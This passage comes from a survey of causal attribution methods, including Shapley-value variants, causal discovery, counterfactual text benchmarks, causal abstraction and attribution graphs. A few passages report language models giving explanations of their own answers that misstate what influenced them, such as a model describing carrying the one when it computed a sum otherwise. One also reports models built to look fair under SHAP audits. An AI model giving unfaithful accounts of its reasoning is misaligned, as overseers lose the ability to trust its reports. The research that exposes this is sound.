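The right-hand side is the definition of marginal filling, and deriving it requires only that the inputs determine the output.

This argument reversed the official justification of SHAP. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the method in 2017, defined its scores by conditional filling. Their software used marginal filling as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that marginal filling was the right choice, and that researchers trying to estimate the conditional version better were making SHAP worse.

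They also compared the two kinds of filling on linear models, taking an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal scores came closer to this standard on both simulated data and smartphone measurements. But marginal filling calculates exactly this quantity for a linear model, so this result was almost guaranteed, and the example with two inputs is better evidence.

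A marginal score is therefore a causal statement about the model's output, although readers often take it as a fact about the outcome. The balance's score of 35,000 would be the same if savings had no effect on repayment, or made it less likely, because the calculation doesn't use data on repayment.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains where the extra credit in conditional scores comes from. With two inputs, a conditional score is the average of the scores from two causal models, one in which the first input affects the second and one in which the second affects the first. Salary's 22,750 is the average of 37,500, which includes credit for salary's effect on bank balance, and 8,000, which is what remains if balance gets credit for an effect on salary. Bank balance doesn't affect salary, so half of the calculation relies on a false assumption.

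### What each kind of filling costs

Marginal filling has a different problem, which is that mixing one person's values with another's can create people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, a husband who has never married. Rozenfeld's example is a child too young to drive who has a driving licence. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be close to arbitrary, but they still count towards the scores.

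Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe how a dishonest developer could exploit the odd combinations of feature values that SHAP creates. Other researchers had built models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on these combinations, so the models' SHAP scores made them look fair. Rozenfeld regards the combinations as a practical problem that developers can reduce, but conditional filling as wrong in principle. That argument is persuasive for a bank that wants to understand its own classifier, but less so for a regulator examining a classifier that its developer may have designed to pass the test.

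Conditional filling avoids most impossible cases. It also gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use, which can be useful. In redlining, for example, lenders refuse people from certain neighbourhoods as a way of refusing them by race. Suppose a classifier uses the applicant's postcode but not their race, and an auditor adds race to the list of inputs. Marginal filling gives race a score of zero, but conditional filling gives it a nonzero score, which shows that race predicts the decision.

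Conditional scores depend on which inputs are listed. Suppose a program approves a case only if two independent conditions, A and B, both hold. Each holds half the time, and in this case both do. A and B each score 3/8. If an exact copy of B is added as a third input, C, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give A 5/12, and B and C 1/6 each. A's score has risen, and the total for B and its copy has fallen to 1/3, although the program makes the same decisions. If B were a protected characteristic such as sex, two honest auditors of the same program could report different amounts of reliance on it if only one of them included C.

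Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two kinds of filling a catch-22. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that most scores can be read causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, which users rarely state. Marginal filling is an exception when the question is only what changes a program's output, because the assumption it needs is then true by construction. The assumptions needed to answer any wider question have to come from knowledge of the subject.

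### Direct effects and root causes

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) do not dispute this account of marginal filling, but they object that the method captures only direct effects. It gives no credit to a root cause that works entirely through other inputs, which they consider very different from how people assign causes.

Their example is a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Season affects temperature, which affects rentals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model ignores the date and predicts 100 extra rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 15°C. The average is 17°C in October and 7°C in December. On a 13°C day in either month, the prediction is 200 below average, and marginal filling assigns the whole difference to temperature. But 13°C is cold for October and warm for December, so most people would explain the two days differently.

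Heskes and colleagues therefore propose causal Shapley values, which use

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

This expression resembles Janzing and colleagues', but the intervention is now on the features in the world, not on the program's inputs. In a causal graph where season affects temperature, setting the season to December also lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature leaves the season unchanged.

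For the October day, revealing the season first raises the expected prediction by 200. Revealing it after the temperature has no effect, because the model ignores the date. Season therefore gets the average of the two changes, +100, and temperature gets −300. For the December day, season gets −400 and temperature gets +200. Each day's scores add up to −200, and they now show that the season favored rentals in October but not in December.

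The method also splits each score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in output from the feature's own value, with the other features distributed as before. The indirect part is the change from the feature's effect on the others. In the loan example, setting the salary first raises the expected sum by 37,500, of which 15,000 is direct and 22,500 comes through savings. If the balance is already set, the salary adds only the direct 15,000. Salary's causal Shapley value is the average of the two, 26,250, made up of 15,000 direct and 11,250 indirect. Balance gets 23,750, all of it direct.

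Heskes and colleagues also trained a model on real bike rentals in Washington, DC, and compared its predictions for 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed them partly to season and differed between the days. This shows that the method works as intended on real data. The researchers did not test whether people find the result more helpful, and they recommended user studies.

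Data alone cannot supply the causal graph that the method needs. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures for two features, all with the same joint distribution. The first feature causes the second, the second causes the first, a hidden common cause affects both, or each affects the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may do. Neither marginal nor conditional scores differ across the four structures. Causal Shapley values do differ, but only because the user has specified which structure is right.

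Even with the right graph, a causal Shapley value explains the prediction, not the outcome. Opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, for example, would count as an indirect cause of approval.

### Revealing causes before their effects

A year earlier, Frye and colleagues had proposed another way to include causal knowledge, called asymmetric Shapley values, which use conditional filling. Ordinary Shapley values average over every order of the inputs, while asymmetric ones average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Restricting the orders gives up the symmetry property, so two inputs that carry the same information can get different scores.

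In the loan example, only the order with salary first remains. Salary gets 187,500 − 150,000 = 37,500, and balance gets the remaining 12,500. The graph of the world gives the same division. The user can also put effects first instead, which favours immediate causes over root causes.

| Method | Score for salary | Score for balance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Conditional | 22,750 | 27,250 |
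| Causal | 26,250 | 23,750 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 37,500 | 12,500 |

Asymmetric Shapley values don't require a complete causal graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The network was using other features that differ between men and women. A bank or employer that looked only at ordinary Shapley values could easily miss this.

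Heskes and colleagues argue that the method has two weaknesses. One is that it can't distinguish causation from confounding. Suppose salaries and balances are correlated only because careful people both earn more and save more. Then there is no causal order to impose, so asymmetric values become ordinary conditional ones, and salary gets 22,750. The causal Shapley value for salary falls back to 15,000, because setting the salary no longer changes the balance.

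The other weakness of asymmetric scores is that they are sensitive to arrows that have no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a score of ¼, because neither is informative without the other. If the user adds an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and ½ for the second, while the other kinds of score stay the same. An arrow added as a precaution can therefore reduce an input's score to zero.

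Causal Shapley values average over both orders, which is less fragile. But the average includes cases where the effect has its actual value and the cause has not been set, so the effect keeps some credit that a root-cause account would give to the cause (*Causal Integrated Gradients*, 2026). Heskes and colleagues prefer asymmetric values when events have a clear order in time. Users can try both kinds of Shapley value with the software package *shapr* (2025), which asks for a partial causal order and, for causal Shapley values, whether features on the same level share a confounder.

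Another method, Shapley Flow, avoids part of this dispute by scoring the arrows of the graph instead of the features. According to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), the scores along any cut through the graph add up to the same total. In the loan example, the arrows into the decision carry 15,000 from salary and 35,000 from balance. Further back in the graph, the 35,000 divides into 22,500 from salary and 12,500 from the personal term. A reader can see both divisions at once without having to choose between them. However, the user has to supply the whole graph, and the reader has to understand it.

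### When a large breakfast looks protective

So far the disagreement has been about how to divide credit for the model's output. Many people also use attributions to learn which features are associated with the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that a collider can reverse the sign of a score when attributions are used this way.

They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test despite the doctor's instructions. The measured glucose is

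G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, 60 on average, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. In the example, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on the disease. Glucose is a collider, because both breakfast and diabetes raise it.

A glucose reading of 130 on its own puts the chance of diabetes at about 18 per cent. If the patient ate a breakfast with C = 100, the food accounts for most of the reading, and the chance drops to almost zero. If C was only 20, something else must have raised the glucose, and the chance is about 99 per cent. So for a fixed glucose reading, more carbohydrate goes with a lower chance of diabetes.

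An ordinary conditional Shapley value averages carbohydrate's contribution with and without the glucose reading. For the large breakfast, carbohydrate contributes nothing without the reading and about −18 percentage points with it, so its score is about −9. Its score for the small breakfast is about +41. Someone who used these scores to look for risk factors might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

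Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the feature they are scoring differently from the others, which they call its context. They observe the scored feature as usual but set the context by intervention. For a feature X and a context S, the basic difference becomes

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the Shapley formula averages it over all contexts. If a doctor fixed the patient's glucose at 130 from outside, for instance with a drip, the reading would no longer reveal anything about breakfast or diabetes. Knowing what the patient ate would then not change the estimate. Carbohydrate therefore gets exactly zero, whatever the patient ate.

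Glucose's score stays at about −6 points for the large breakfast and +43 for the small one. It still depends on breakfast, because a reading of 130 is stronger evidence of diabetes when the patient has eaten little. But the scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. For the small breakfast, the predicted chance of diabetes is 84 points above the average, and the scores account for only 43 of those points. Martin and Haufe accept this gap as a consequence of treating the features unequally.

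The same problem appears when body mass index (BMI) replaces breakfast. In the simulated data, as in life, a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. But BMI and diabetes both affect blood sugar, and ordinary Shapley values make a high BMI look protective. cc-Shapley gives it a positive score. In 3,000 randomly generated linear models, conditioning on a collider often changed the apparent importance of another feature a great deal, while intervening on the collider left it almost unchanged. In real measurements of proteins in cells, cc-Shapley kept a slight positive association that ordinary scores blurred or reversed. The simulations are stronger evidence, because nobody knows the true importance of those proteins.

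The negative score for carbohydrate is correct as an explanation of a classifier, because a good classifier should lower its estimate for a patient who has just eaten a large breakfast. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values also give carbohydrate a negative score, for the same reason. The score describes the classifier's output, and it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the disease.

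cc-Shapley scores are not measures of what causes the outcome either. Glucose scores highly because it is a sign of diabetes, and lowering it for the test would cure nobody. An earlier method called do-Shapley counts only the effect of each feature on the outcome itself. In the breakfast example it gives zero to both carbohydrate and glucose. Martin and Haufe treat this as a limitation, since a useful test then appears irrelevant, but it is the correct answer for someone who wants to know what to change to prevent diabetes.

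Using cc-Shapley requires a causal graph that includes the outcome and has no hidden confounders. It also requires fitting new models for each context, and the number of contexts doubles with each added feature. Scoring each feature on its own would avoid collider bias with much less computation, but it would miss features that matter only in combination, such as the two yes-or-no inputs above.

### Estimating the graph from data

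Most users don't have a causal graph. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use causal discovery to estimate one, a step with errors of its own. Their method then makes two changes to the scores. It fills in missing inputs according to the estimated graph, much as causal Shapley values do. It also multiplies each feature's score by a weight

γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ |Wⱼ|

where Wᵢ is the feature's estimated total effect on the outcome. Finally, it rescales the scores so that they add up to the prediction's distance from the average.

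In one simulated dataset, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee, but coffee has no effect on cancer. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95 and smoking 3.24. Causal SHAP, the method from Ng and colleagues, gave coffee zero, smoking 5.35 and stress 0.26. These scores are very close to the ones they treated as the truth, which were 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress and came from a SHAP analysis that left out coffee.

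But this comparison also removes coffee from the standard. Coffee gets zero weight because it doesn't cause cancer, and it would get zero weight even if the model relied on it for every prediction. A hospital checking whether its model used an irrelevant habit as a shortcut would see a zero and be reassured, even if it did. Causal SHAP mixes causes of the model's output with causes of the outcome in a single number, which can mislead readers about either.

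The results on real data are also modest. Ng and colleagues used two medical datasets and an insertion test, which adds features from most to least important and measures how well the model predicts at each step. On irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on a standard measure of accuracy, and the best competing method scored 0.8589. On colorectal cancer, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Both gaps are far smaller than the variation between runs. Features that predict well also score highly on this test whether or not they are causes, so a larger gap would not have shown that the method finds causes.

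### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

These methods usually explain one trained model. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the training data, so retraining produces a slightly different model. When features are correlated, the new model may rely on them in different proportions and predict equally well.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this limits any ranking of correlated features by importance. They consider three desirable properties:

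- A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model relies more on j.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced.
- A complete ranking decides every pair, with no ties.

No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if some of the possible models rely more on feature j and others more on feature k. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. If it is also stable, it puts j above k for every model. But a faithful ranking must put k above j for the models that rely more on k. Caraker and colleagues have verified this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

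The condition is common in practice. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In one of their examples, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Depending on the random seed, the number that starts the training process, the lender could cite either insufficient income or excessive debt.

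Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brought reversals below 1 per cent in their tests. Features that matter equally then receive tied scores, and the letter would give both reasons together. Averaging is a sensible way to find out what a training procedure tends to produce, but it is less suitable for the letter. The bank used a single model to refuse the applicant, and that model may have relied mainly on income. The applicant has a right to know about that model, and an average that includes models the bank never used could obscure what it relied on.

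They also claim that switching to another variant of SHAP does not solve the problem. For conditional SHAP, they prove this when two features have equal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in the causal graph. The proof doesn't cover pairs such as salary and balance, where one causes the other. If the effects differ enough, the ranking can become stable.

It is unclear from their simulations how large the difference must be. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one table shows rankings reversing 48 per cent of the time, and another shows no reversals. The alternative they tested was the interventional setting of the standard SHAP software, which they acknowledge does not exactly implement causal or conditional scores. The theorem is sound, but these experiments reveal little about asymmetric or causal Shapley values.

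Still, the reversals are a useful warning against reading the scores as facts about the world. Retraining a credit model with a new random seed does not change why people repay their loans, so if retraining swaps income and debt in the ranking, the ranking cannot have been a list of the causes of repayment.

### The question behind each score

The choice of method depends on the question and on how much the user knows about the causal graph.

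| Method | Question it answers | Causal knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | How much does each input value move the program's output? | Only that the inputs determine the output |
| Conditional Shapley values | How much does learning each value change the expected output? | None, but a statistical model of how the inputs go together |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | How much does each feature add to the expected output when causes come before effects? | At least part of the causal order |
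| Causal Shapley values | How much would setting each feature in the world change the output, including through other features? | A partial causal order, and which correlations come from confounders |
| Shapley Flow | How much of the output passes along each arrow? | A complete causal graph of the features |
| do-Shapley | How much does each feature affect the outcome? | A causal graph that includes the outcome |
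| cc-Shapley | What does each feature indicate about the outcome when the others are set from outside? | A causal graph that includes the outcome, with no hidden confounders |
| Causal SHAP | How much does the output depend on each feature, weighted by the feature's estimated effect on the outcome? | None from the user, but the estimated graph must be right and leave out no common causes |
| Averaging over retrained models | Which inputs matter on average to models from the same training procedure? | Only that the inputs determine the output |

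## Computational tests of whether a causal explanation is right

A causal explanation states what would happen if something changed, so researchers can check it by making the change. If a bank tells an applicant that $30,000 in savings would have been enough for approval, anyone with access to the classifier can enter that figure and look at the decision. Other explanations are harder to check. Researchers can't raise a thousand people's salaries to test a causal graph of the world. Rudeness in a restaurant review isn't a separate input that they can change, and the units in a neural network aren't labeled to show which concepts they represent.

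### Estimating a graph from data

When researchers can't intervene, they often use causal discovery to estimate the causal graph from recorded data. *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* (Robeer, Bex and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main algorithms. One of the best established, the PC algorithm, relies on tests of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one tells you nothing about the other.

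The algorithm starts by drawing a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, either in general or among cases with the same values of some other variables. It then looks for colliders, which are variables that two others both cause. In a bank's records, thrift and salary are unrelated in general, so the algorithm would remove the line between them. They become related among people with the same balance, so it would draw arrows from both into balance.

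Other patterns do not reveal the direction of an effect. Suppose salary affects balance, and balance affects how much people spend on holidays. Salary and holiday spending are then related in general, but not among people with the same balance. The records would show the same pattern if holiday spending affected balance and balance affected salary, or if balance affected both of the others. The algorithm therefore leaves the two lines without arrowheads, and more data of the same kind would not settle the direction. The direction matters to the refused loan applicant, who needs a salary of $85,000 if salary affects balance, but $100,000 if balance affects salary.

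Some algorithms determine the direction of more causal arrows by making stronger assumptions. LiNGAM, for example, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that does not follow a bell curve. FCI assumes less than PC because it allows for hidden confounders. It puts a small circle at any end of a line where the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs. Its results are therefore more cautious, but they give the applicant less information.

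Chance causes further errors. Ten unrelated variables form 45 pairs, and a test with the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate will find a relationship in about two of them. Small samples can also hide real relationships, and if the algorithm wrongly removes one line, it can then point neighbouring arrows the wrong way.

To measure such errors, researchers run the algorithms on systems whose graph they already know. The usual score, the structural Hamming distance, is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the estimated graph. One common benchmark uses measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, for which biologists accept a network of 17 arrows. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle et al., 2020) compared several algorithms on this benchmark, and the best estimate needed 12 corrections, compared with 17 for a graph with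 no arrows.

Results on simulated data often look better than results on real data, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found a flaw in many simulations in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*. Variables further along the arrows tend to vary more, so an algorithm can do well by sorting variables by their variance. Rescaling the variables removes this clue, and several algorithms then perform much worse. A bank's records would not contain this clue, because the variance of a salary depends on whether the bank records it in dollars or thousands of dollars.

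The score also counts all mistakes equally. Reversing the arrow from salary to balance would change the advice to the applicant, while an extra arrow between two variables that the classifier ignores might change nothing. A low score therefore does not guarantee that the graph is good enough for a particular explanation.

Robeer and colleagues apply causal discovery to a classifier that labels the emotions in Reddit comments. They describe each comment by features such as its length, the presence of male words and the intensity of feeling, add the classifier's prediction as another variable, and estimate a causal graph of all these variables. Because nobody has a true graph of the classifier for comparison, they propose checking how much the features reveal about the classifier's behaviour and how stable the graph is. Any arrow from length to the prediction is still inferred from correlations,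 but a researcher can test it by lengthening some comments and seeing whether the predictions change.

### Rewriting a text to change one concept

Changing only the opinion of the service expressed in a text is harder than changing the text's length. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews for *CEBaB*. They began with 2,299 real reviews and asked for the versions that the reviewer would have written if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different. For example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter might become one that praises both. Five people judged each of the 15,089 texts in the resulting collection. For 99 per cent of the edits, the majority agreed that the text expressed the intended change.

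With such pairs, the effect of a concept on a model is a simple difference:

effect = prediction for the edited review − prediction for the original

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edited review. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the measured effect.

The same pairs show how the edits changed people's ratings of the reviews. The table compares these changes with those in the predictions of BERT, a language model trained here to predict ratings from one to five stars.

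| Aspect changed from bad to good | Average change in people's rating | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of figures well aligned, and both sets rank the aspects in the same order. But service affects the model's ratings about 45 per cent more than it affects people's. A correct explanation of the model should give service an effect of 1.42 stars, but a restaurant owner would be wrong to take that as the effect on human readers.

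Most explanation methods did badly on this test. A simple baseline, which found another real review with the desired combination of opinions and used the model's prediction for it, matched or beat all of them, including ConceptSHAP, which assigns Shapley values to concepts instead of inputs. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline because it used information that ConceptSHAP lacked, namely which change to make and estimates of all the opinions in the review. Still, the result is relevant to a bank or hospital choosing a method, because it shows that a complex method can do worse than looking up a similar case.

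CEBaB's reviews are short, and its four concepts are related only in simple ways. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor in which a structural causal model produces the texts. In one of its three datasets, equations with random noise determine an imaginary job applicant's race, gender, education, work experience and other characteristics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, then writes a personal statement from these values, a template and details about the applicant's life. To create a counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, template and details, change one characteristic, run the equations again and have GPT-4o write a new statement. The other datasets contain interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work and forum posts from people describing their symptoms.

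This procedure measures a different kind of effect from CEBaB's. A person who edits a CEBaB review changes one aspect and leaves the others alone, so the comparison measures a direct effect. In the job dataset, gender affects an applicant's quality only through variables such as education and work experience. Changing the gender can therefore change the education in the new statement, so the comparison measures the total effect. An explanation could be right about one effect and wrong about the other, much as marginal and causal Shapley values can both be right about the loan.

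Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They measured the error in each estimated effect, where 0 is perfect, and how often a method put two effects in the right order, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. The best method looked for a similar real text by comparing the internal activity of a model trained on the same task. Its error was 0.34 and its ordering score was 0.74. Using a language model to write the counterfactual text gave an error of 0.55 and an ordering score of 0.49, no better than guessing.

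Earlier researchers had found the opposite on CEBaB, where counterfactuals generated by a language model did better than similar real texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which were the standard in CEBaB, but don't have access to the equations that define the right answer in LIBERTy. This is plausible, and it means that we can't tell from either ranking which method is better in general. LIBERTy's exact answers also depend on artificial texts, and Toker and colleagues don't claim that their graphs describe real hiring or real disease.

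The benchmark can also measure a model's sensitivity without any explanation method. In the job dataset, changing an applicant's race shifted GPT-4o's predictions by 0.417 on average, compared with a true effect of 0.636 in the equations. For age, the figures were 0.355 and 0.913. Toker and colleagues think developers had trained the model to pay less attention to such characteristics. The nurse interviews fit this account less well, because there race shifted GPT-4o's predictions by 0.724, compared with a true effect of 0.484, and by more than it did for any of the other four models.

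### Testing a model's own reasons

Rewriting questions can also test the reasons a language model gives for its answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one of them changed. They estimated how much each concept affected the tested model's answers and compared this with how often the model's explanations implied that the concept mattered. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations left out the influence of a person's identity. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

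A bank's letter explaining a decision would be misleading if it cited only a low balance when a different postcode would have reversed the decision. The letter might sound reasonable and the balance might really be low, so only changing the postcode would reveal the problem. When the test involves rewriting a question, the rewrite may change the tone or detail as well as the intended concept, making it unclear which change affected the answer.

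### Matching an algorithm to a network

Rewriting can test what a model responds to, but not how it works inside. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a large network. Under this theory, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that compares two pairs of items. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

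The network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum d₁ = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers calculate

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × (d₁ + d₂))

and the network answers "yes" if y = 0. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together play the role of B₁, and h₃ and h₄ the role of B₂.

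An interchange intervention tests this by copying part of the network's activity from a run on one input into a run on another. In this example, the base input is 1, 0, 1, 1. Its first pair differs and its second matches, so d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and y = 0.01, and the network outputs "no". The source input is 0, 0, 0, 1, whose first pair matches. The researcher runs the network on the source, records that h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and then runs it on the base with h₁ and h₂ set to those recorded values.

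With B₁ taken from the source and B₂ from the base, both variables indicate that their pair matches, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes". In the network, d₁ is now 0 and d₂ is still 0, so y = 0 and the answer changes to "yes", even though the first two inputs are still 1 and 0. There are 16 possible inputs, so each variable can be tested on 256 combinations of base and source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these combinations in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's, and here it is 100 per cent.

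This is a stronger test than looking for units that correlate with B₁. A network may contain information that it never uses, and copying that information from another input would not change its answer.

Networks that learn from data rarely have a separate group of units for each of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues report finding no such groups in a network trained on this task. They found a match only after rotating the layer, which means describing its activity along new axes that each combine many units. A method called distributed alignment search adjusts the rotation until interchange interventions give the results that the algorithm predicts.

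### Can any algorithm match any network?

A search over ways of describing a network may find a match with an algorithm even when the network doesn't implement it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the description can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can lead to any of the possible answers, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

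Every input produces a distinct pattern of activations in the network, so a complicated enough function can identify each pattern, compute what the algorithm would do, and put the network into a state that produces that answer. The network then appears to implement the algorithm even though the function is doing the computation.

Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in practice, even with networks that could not do the task. In their language task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something away. The model has to name Juana as the recipient. Using a flexible function, they matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, with 100 per cent accuracy. One model with 410 million parameters began to show any ability at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the flexible function gave a nearly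 perfect match throughout training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only once training was complete.

One reply is to allow only rotations or other linear functions, on the theory that networks store concepts linearly. But Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that some concepts are stored differently. A test limited to linear functions may miss those concepts, though without any limit researchers will find any concept they look for.

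Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, since the function gives someone control over the network's answers. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good one should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child who compares shapes and faces is using the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, the child should also be able to compare shapes and arrows.

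The critics' own experiments support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible function on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input therefore seems a better safeguard than a high score on familiar ones. The new inputs have to differ in more than wording, however, because the function did well on unseen sentences with familiar names.

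*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem remains even if the search is limited to linear functions. Its example is a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose one direction in the model's internal activity distinguishes men from women, and a separate direction controls the verb. A linear function can join the two, so that copying the activity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes "is" to "are". The intervention works even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

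The researchers found such a false connection in an addition task. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1. If a network does the same, replacing its carry value with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a function only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found two dimensions of activity in Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, where this intervention often worked.

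They then deleted those two dimensions. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and deleting random dimensions gave about the same accuracy. The model hardly needed the supposed carry, so it was probably adding in another way. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Deletion still takes little work, and a researcher who had looked only at the interchange interventions would have reported that the model carries the one.

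### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about the algorithm before the test begins. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, start from the network instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes them. To build a graph, researchers replace parts of a language model with a substitute made of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the answer.

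Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". For a sum such as 36 + 59, the graph showed one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its response described carrying the one instead.

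These interventions are better evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes the substitute, which doesn't behave exactly like the original model. The graph also leaves out how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples therefore show what the method can reveal when it works, but it will probably fail on a new prompt.

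### SHAP scores for internal features

Intervening on every feature takes a lot of computation, which attribution scores could reduce if they identified the important features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, using sentences from film reviews. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish positive from negative reviews using the features active in one layer, and calculated SHAP scores for that classifier. They then increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's probability of predicting "wonderful" relative to "awful".

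Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was weak, at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network, where 1 would be a perfect match. The sign of the scores did not reliably show whether a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. Those correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, which could easily be due to chance.

The result for direction is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems, because the researchers averaged the signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear classifier, each score is a feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which here came from a background sample of the same collection of reviews. The positive and negative scores therefore almost cancel out, and the sign of the remainder depends largely on which sentences were in each sample. Scores for individual sentences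 avoid this problem, and among active features they agreed slightly better with the measured direction, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09.

SHAP explained the classifier, while the interventions changed GPT-2, and the two models may use the same features differently. A low correlation between the scores and the effects could therefore result from a problem with either SHAP or the classifier. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

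Its warning about agreement between methods is more convincing. For the neural network, SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80), but all three agreed poorly with the measured effects. An auditor who got similar rankings from several methods might take this as confirmation, when the methods may only share the same mistake.

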